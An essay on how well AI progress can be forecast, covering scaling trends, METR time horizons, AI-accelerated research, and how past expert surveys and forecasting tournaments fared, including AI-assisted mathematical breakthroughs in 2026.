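A model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 95% has improved steadily, but for users with multi-step tasks it has gone from nearly useless to fairly useful. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the numbers would differ in practice.

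Researchers disagree about whether AI models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps resulted from how the tasks were scored. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, the models' arithmetic improved gradually. On one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which gave credit only for an exactly correct answer.

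Schaeffer's objection helps forecasters more than users. Someone who needs a correct invoice can't use one with only most of its digits right, so the jump in usefulness is real. But a forecaster who tracks partial credit may be able to predict the jump.

Developers have had some success with this approach. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta predicted how much probability the model would give to correct exam answers, then used the results of earlier models to convert that into a score. The forecast for the largest model was only slightly too low. Multiple-choice scores are generally harder to predict because they also depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer. These forecasts were also easier to make than one for 2040, because they concerned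 the developer's next model and a test that already existed.

The rate at which loss falls can also change. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall of that size would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

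Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as evidence that larger training runs were still producing better models. The acceleration doesn't refute the Chinchilla formula, which relates loss to model size and the amount of training text but doesn't include the date. How fast loss falls each year also depends on how quickly companies buy chips and find better methods, so a forecaster has to predict both.

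### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, which is easier to interpret than loss. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, timed experts on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

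To calculate it, METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for a task, not the time an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people, and that the person in this comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at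 a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the task length they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

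Figures this high are rough. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks then in the set that take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

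The choice of tasks and starting date also affects the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that an earlier revision of the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. With the revised tasks, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

Some critics question whether multiplying a time horizon by the same factor always represents the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in how hard they are for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed that easier range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour. Part of the speed-up after 2023 may therefore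 come from the scale rather than from faster improvement in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends the objection to every measure of AI, because without a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, people can't tell whether ability grows exponentially.

### Ten more years of doubling

Forecasters use the time horizon heavily despite its faults. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months. The table starts from a 40-hour week and counts 2,000 hours as a year of work.

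| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth | Task length after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17.1 | 145,000-fold | 2,900 years of work |
| 4 months | 30 | 1.1 billion-fold | 21 million years of work |
| 3.6 months | 33.3 | 11 billion-fold | 216 million years of work |

All three rates come from the same research programme, but extending them ten years gives results that differ by up to a factor of 75,000. Doubling the period to twenty years squares each growth factor.

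*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Over ten years, the error in the doubling time matters more, even though it is smaller. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it shifts any forecast date by about five months. A 10% error in the rate produces the tenfold difference between the last two rows of the table.

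The trend is more useful for nearer dates. Going from week-long tasks to year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings, which is a little over three years at the slowest of these rates and under two at the fastest, and a planner could work with that range. Nobody could check the ten-year figures, because no person can do a task that takes 2,900 years. Dividing the work among a large team wouldn't make them checkable, because METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

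### Test scores and useful work

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR's researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

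Data from OpenAI and Google suggest a large gap between published trends and how well AI completes their employees' real tasks (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Naam's extension of the METR trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Those figures may be too pessimistic because some real requests are impossible, an objection Naam acknowledges. If nobody can do more than a fifth of the requests in an office, no system can reach 80% success on tasks of any length. Still, impossible requests would not explain why models fail at judgment tasks that people can do.

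A constant gap would matter less to a long-range forecast than its size suggests. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag behind the METR trend by a little over two years. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extended METR trend. That is a short record, but if the pattern continues, the ten-year table describes progress on tests rather than on real work.

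### Should developers track perplexity instead?

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare models by perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on any particular set of tasks. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A loss of L corresponds to a perplexity of e^L, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki argues that training a model to predict a huge body of text produces its intelligence, and that later methods mostly harness it. If so, progress at prediction would be the best guide to progress in AI, and companies could use it to set shared safety standards.

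A common objection is that developers can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction, mainly in the later stages of training. In a survey of forecasters, METR defined progress by the economic value a panel of experts would assign to the models, rather than by perplexity, because perplexity misses the gains from reasoning models. OpenAI concedes in its post that written reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

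Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much the measure misses by comparing models with public parameters that predicted text equally well but came out at different times. Their benchmark scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress would have continued even if text prediction had stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

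That makes perplexity on its own a poor basis for forecasting abilities, although it may still give early signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. Its values also depend on the text and on how software splits that text into tokens, so OpenAI's 0.91 for GPT-4 on code can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94.

### Why the trends may bend

Small changes in the doubling time also make a large difference over ten years. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before. After ten years, the horizon will have doubled 14.5 times and grown about 24,000-fold, compared with a billion-fold if every doubling took four months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, which only shows that the pattern would have to change before then.

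Money, chips and power will limit growth at some point. If a company spent $1 billion on a training run and tripled the budget every year, a run ten years later would cost $59 trillion, about half of the world's annual output. Spending therefore can't keep tripling for a decade, although cheaper chips and better methods can get more out of each dollar. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build.

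Text may run out sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, even the lower of Hoffmann's two recommended amounts of text would use nearly all of it. Developers can reuse text or have models generate more, but a scaling law fitted to human text used only once may not apply to reused or generated text.

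New training methods can make progress faster than the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. The speed-up may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress rose to about tenfold a year while companies moved computing power into reinforcement learning, and that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizable share of the total computing power. The slowdown had not yet appeared in November 2026, when the reported rate was a doubling every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold a year.

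### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, progress could accelerate even while the number of human researchers grows slowly. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators had unusual access to the company. They concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

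The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

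Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, then going from two units to four without buying chips any faster requires three units from methods, so that work must go three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to

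√(labour × experiments)

and making it two to three times as fast with the same experiments takes four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain, and it depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

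Choosing experiments better would let researchers learn more from the same computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in mid-2026 showed Claude Opus 5 matching human experts at choosing experiments, on tasks where the results could be checked. If that carries over to the companies' own research, a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress less than Cotra's formula implies. It may not carry over to more open-ended work, because models did poorly at designing evaluations for METR.

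The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, builds this feedback into a mathematical model. One milestone in the model is the automated coder, reached when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A simplified version of the model takes the current speed-up from AI, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. In mid-2026, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the speed-up needed for the automated coder at 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

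The first two inputs are hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026. A METR study of programmers had found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months.

The group's dates have moved as its inputs changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had shortened the assumed doubling time of the METR horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, after METR's report on Anthropic, all of the group's forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. That is the point at which a company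 would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Other forecasters have been more doubtful. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier tournaments, how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to assume AI had beaten human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. The survey was small and took place before the evidence from Anthropic, but it suggests that seeing AI win such a comparison could settle much of the disagreement.

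### What nobody can know in advance

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Chip makers used Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, to schedule their research, which helped the doubling continue. A forecast of dangerous AI could have the opposite effect if governments responded to it by slowing development. Lifland and colleagues' date of 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a later arrival after such a slowdown wouldn't show that they were wrong.

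In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover later, since anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. For example, a forecaster who described the Transformer in detail in 2016 would have invented it a year before it was published.

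Popper's argument rules out knowing what a discovery will be, but people can sometimes predict that one will come. For decades, engineers planned for denser chips without knowing how they would make them. Such forecasts depend on discoveries continuing at roughly their past rate, which no trend line can guarantee. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast that a shortage will raise prices.

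Some facts about the 2030s and 2040s don't depend on unknown discoveries. A data centre can't use more electricity than its supply provides, so plans for power stations and chip factories put rough limits on computing power a few years ahead. Incentives are fairly stable too. If a system does a job well for a tenth of the wage, many employers will want it, whatever its design.

Adoption also takes time. In 1900, nearly two decades after Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1920 they supplied about half. Owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit fully. Chatbots spread much faster, reaching over a billion weekly users within four years of ChatGPT's release, because people already had phones and computers. Adoption may again be slow where a change requires new buildings, licences or laws. It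 may be easier to forecast when a regulator will allow an AI system to prescribe drugs in a hospital than to forecast the system's time horizon in 2036.

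## How past forecasts of AI turned out

Only forecasts made at least ten years ago can show directly how well people can predict AI that far ahead, and there are few good ones. The most famous are by the computer scientist Herbert Simon. In 1958, he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

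Simon had a good sense of what computers would eventually do, but he expected it much too soon. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after his deadline. His prediction about a theorem is harder to date. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, though mathematicians might disagree about how important it was. By a stricter standard, the prediction came true only with the proofs of 2026, 58 years late. No machine in 1985 came close to doing all the work a person can do.

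People retell failed predictions because they failed, so Simon's may not be typical. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would match human thinking. They reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint of any range. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists and other non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

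If people in every decade say "about twenty years", most of them must be wrong, and we can't tell from the forecast alone which decade will be right. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people become good judges when they quickly find out whether they were right, and long-range forecasters don't. Their comparison is limited because it relied on looking at graphs and covered only published predictions. They did find evidence against the popular theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

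Luke Muehlhauser, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for a better record in other fields and concluded that old long-range forecasts are hard to learn from. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without saying what would count as one. A more precise forecast, made in 1980, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and simply extending the existing trend might have worked as well. Few of the forecasters gave probabilities either, so it is hard to judge how well they did. Getting half of one's predictions right is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure of each, but a good one for someone who was 50% sure.

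The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by collecting precise political forecasts, some for 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, though Muehlhauser found that the fall was smaller than people often claim. In the 25-year forecasts, specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can help over decades, at least on some questions about things that rarely change.

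### The 2016 survey, ten years on

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In 2022 they asked a mostly new group the same questions. Alexander graded both sets of answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows the nine milestones Alexander counted as reached in both gradings, two that were still unmet, and two in mathematics that AI has reached since. Each forecast is the median year for a 50% chance of success.

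| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group previously unknown objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
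| Write short Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
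| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

In 2023, the 2016 group's forecasts looked very accurate. Its medians were too early for six milestones and too late for six, a balance expected of good medians, and it predicted the correct year for the history essay. The 2022 group was too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached, and it had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some of these had already happened before the survey, including the poker win, which the group expected in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five more that the group had expected to take four to ten years.

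Oddly, researchers with six more years of evidence did much worse. Alexander suspects that both groups chose time spans that sounded reasonable, such as a few years for something fairly easy and fifty for something very hard. People who always say "about seven years" will look accurate if they are asked seven years before the event. The dates support his explanation, since 15 of the 32 medians in 2016 were 2026, exactly ten years away. The typical median also moved three years later between the surveys, although a forecast based on firm knowledge should change only in response to news. The wording of the questions mattered too. Researchers gave 2020 as the year by which AI had an even chance of being able to classify images in a certain way, but when asked about 2026 they also said 50%.

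Comparing the predicted order of milestones with the actual order tests forecasts without depending on luck with dates. In 2022, the researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds first. Their full ranking of tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI mastered them, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

The mathematical forecasts missed by much more than the others. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The best student scored 90. The result came about 26 years before the 2016 survey's median forecast. If the 2026 proofs count, AI also proved publishable theorems 40 years before the median forecast for that milestone. The survey required AI to choose which theorems to prove, and to prove them routinely and without help. People chose the problems that AI solved in 2026, so a strict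 judge could still consider this milestone unmet.

The median forecast dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed by the end of 2026. Alexander's grading stops in 2023, so some of the late milestones, such as laundry, may have been reached since. Only four of the medians were more than ten years away, two of them for the mathematical milestones. The survey is therefore much better evidence about forecasts five or ten years ahead than about forecasts twenty years ahead.

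### Forecasts for the next few years

Short-range forecasts are better documented, because the organisers wrote precise questions in advance and scored the answers. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

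| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. On the climate questions the specialists were further off, because they again expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did. The climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters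 expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. A government that wants a three-year forecast should therefore start with the trend and ask for good reasons before departing from it.

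The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. They found almost no relationship between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. With only 38 questions over three years, they could have missed a weak relationship, but nobody can yet use these accuracy scores to decide between competing forecasts for 2045.

The website AI Digest ran a much shorter-range survey around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. The group was unusual. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI published the results.

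| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning (1 = expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
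| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low, and one was too high. Forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified reasoned that companies competed hard on it and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Their reasoning was sensible, and Epoch AI can't explain why scores stopped near 80%.

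The respondents forecast only about half the true revenue, even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting value. The real rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. They also greatly overestimated how many Americans would be worried about technology.

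The survey also asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score, the squared-error measure explained earlier, is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, but the forecasters were most wrong on the weapons question, which mattered most for safety. Many of them doubted that a model could give useful help to people with little training.

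AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a site that scores volunteers' forecasts. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula, based on how often similar things had happened before, by 1.25 points across all questions but by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Those particular questions may just have been harder.

### Panel forecasts that AI passed within months

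The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks leading computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. AI has already reached some levels that the panel's median expert did not expect until 2030.

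One of the panel's questions concerned FrontierMath, a math benchmark run by Epoch AI. When the panel first answered in mid-2025, the best model had solved 19% of the problems, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark by then, but the panel's question concerns the original problems, so the official figure may differ.

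In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 did so within weeks of the survey closing. The experts' forecast was much too low, but the jump was smaller than the percentages make it seem. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had between them already solved three.

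The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, this time at an 80% success rate. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the progress expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

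These examples exaggerate how badly the panel is doing, because a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low before 2030 but can't be shown to be too high until then. Even if half of the panel's forecasts were too high and half too low, nearly all the forecasts already known to be wrong in 2026 would be too low. The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem because all its questions ended on the same day, and its benchmark errors went in both directions.

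### The Millennium Prize problems

Mathematics is the best test so far of whether experts can foresee a breakthrough. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. From 18 August to 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the other six. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The answers for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more.

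Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might need another year or year and a half. Sceptics could cite the president of the Clay Institute, who said that June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Many sceptics thought the problems required deep new concepts, and several said AI would first need an entirely new design.

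On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow ever allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed at some point. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found a case where this happens in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hassabis had been nearly right about the date, though the solution came from a rival company.

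In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Many of them rarely update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

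Forecasters had earlier warnings. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026), and the Navier-Stokes problem was resolved in September. The date forecast on Metaculus moved earlier between July and November, but much too slowly.

### Scoring the panel

The answer to LEAP's question is yes only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

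Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, studied the Clay Institute's rules before answering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the Clay Institute accepts a solution only after a suitable journal has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. On this reading, a proof from September 2026 can't count before September 2028. It could also miss the 2030 deadline, since the Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. But LEAP's terms mention only a report that a solution has been found, not a prize, so an earlier statement by the Clay Institute might be enough.

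The score depends heavily on which reading the organisers adopt. Lower is better.

| Deadline | Median expert's forecast | Brier score if the answer is yes | Brier score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The 10% forecast could thus get an excellent score for 2027, even though AI did the mathematics more than a year before the deadline. That score would reward careful reading of the rules rather than an understanding of AI. Many experts with low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule, so the 10% only partly reflects what they thought AI could do.

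The 2040 forecast is a better test, because a two-year delay hardly matters over fifteen years. Half of the experts gave at most a 60% chance that AI would help to solve at least one of the six remaining problems by then. Spread evenly, that is at most about 6% a year, yet AI solved one within a year of the survey closing. Some experts had been sceptical because they thought a new kind of design was necessary, but the systems that solved the problems were large language models working as agents.

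The scoring also depends on how much credit AI deserves. The Navier-Stokes proof relied on a method developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who showed how to build infinite speeds by combining infinitely many layers of flow. Their version needed an irregular force to push the fluid, and the AI agents found a way to make the force smooth, as the prize problem requires. OpenAI's researchers also passed key ideas between teams of agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models. AI's contribution probably meets LEAP's standard of substantial help, but it is unclear whether people could have finished the proof without AI.

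The same proof might not count for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires AI to work alone and a journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Another 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counts solutions with or without AI, so they thought the correct outcome more likely than not. On Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 225 forecasters gave 40%. Multiplying the last two figures gives roughly a 23% chance of a solution by AI before 2028, more than twice LEAP's 10%. The comparison is rough because different people answered at different times, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on who answers and exactly what the question requires.

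In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something people can't forecast. They distinguished steady work, whose duration managers can often estimate, from insight, which may come tomorrow or in a century. The forecasters' miss supports their view. But OpenAI's Navier-Stokes effort looked partly like steady work, since the company spent several million dollars on computing and had thousands of agents try different approaches. If money can buy some of what used to require insight, forecasts of mathematics may become easier, though nobody knows how many other fields this would apply to.

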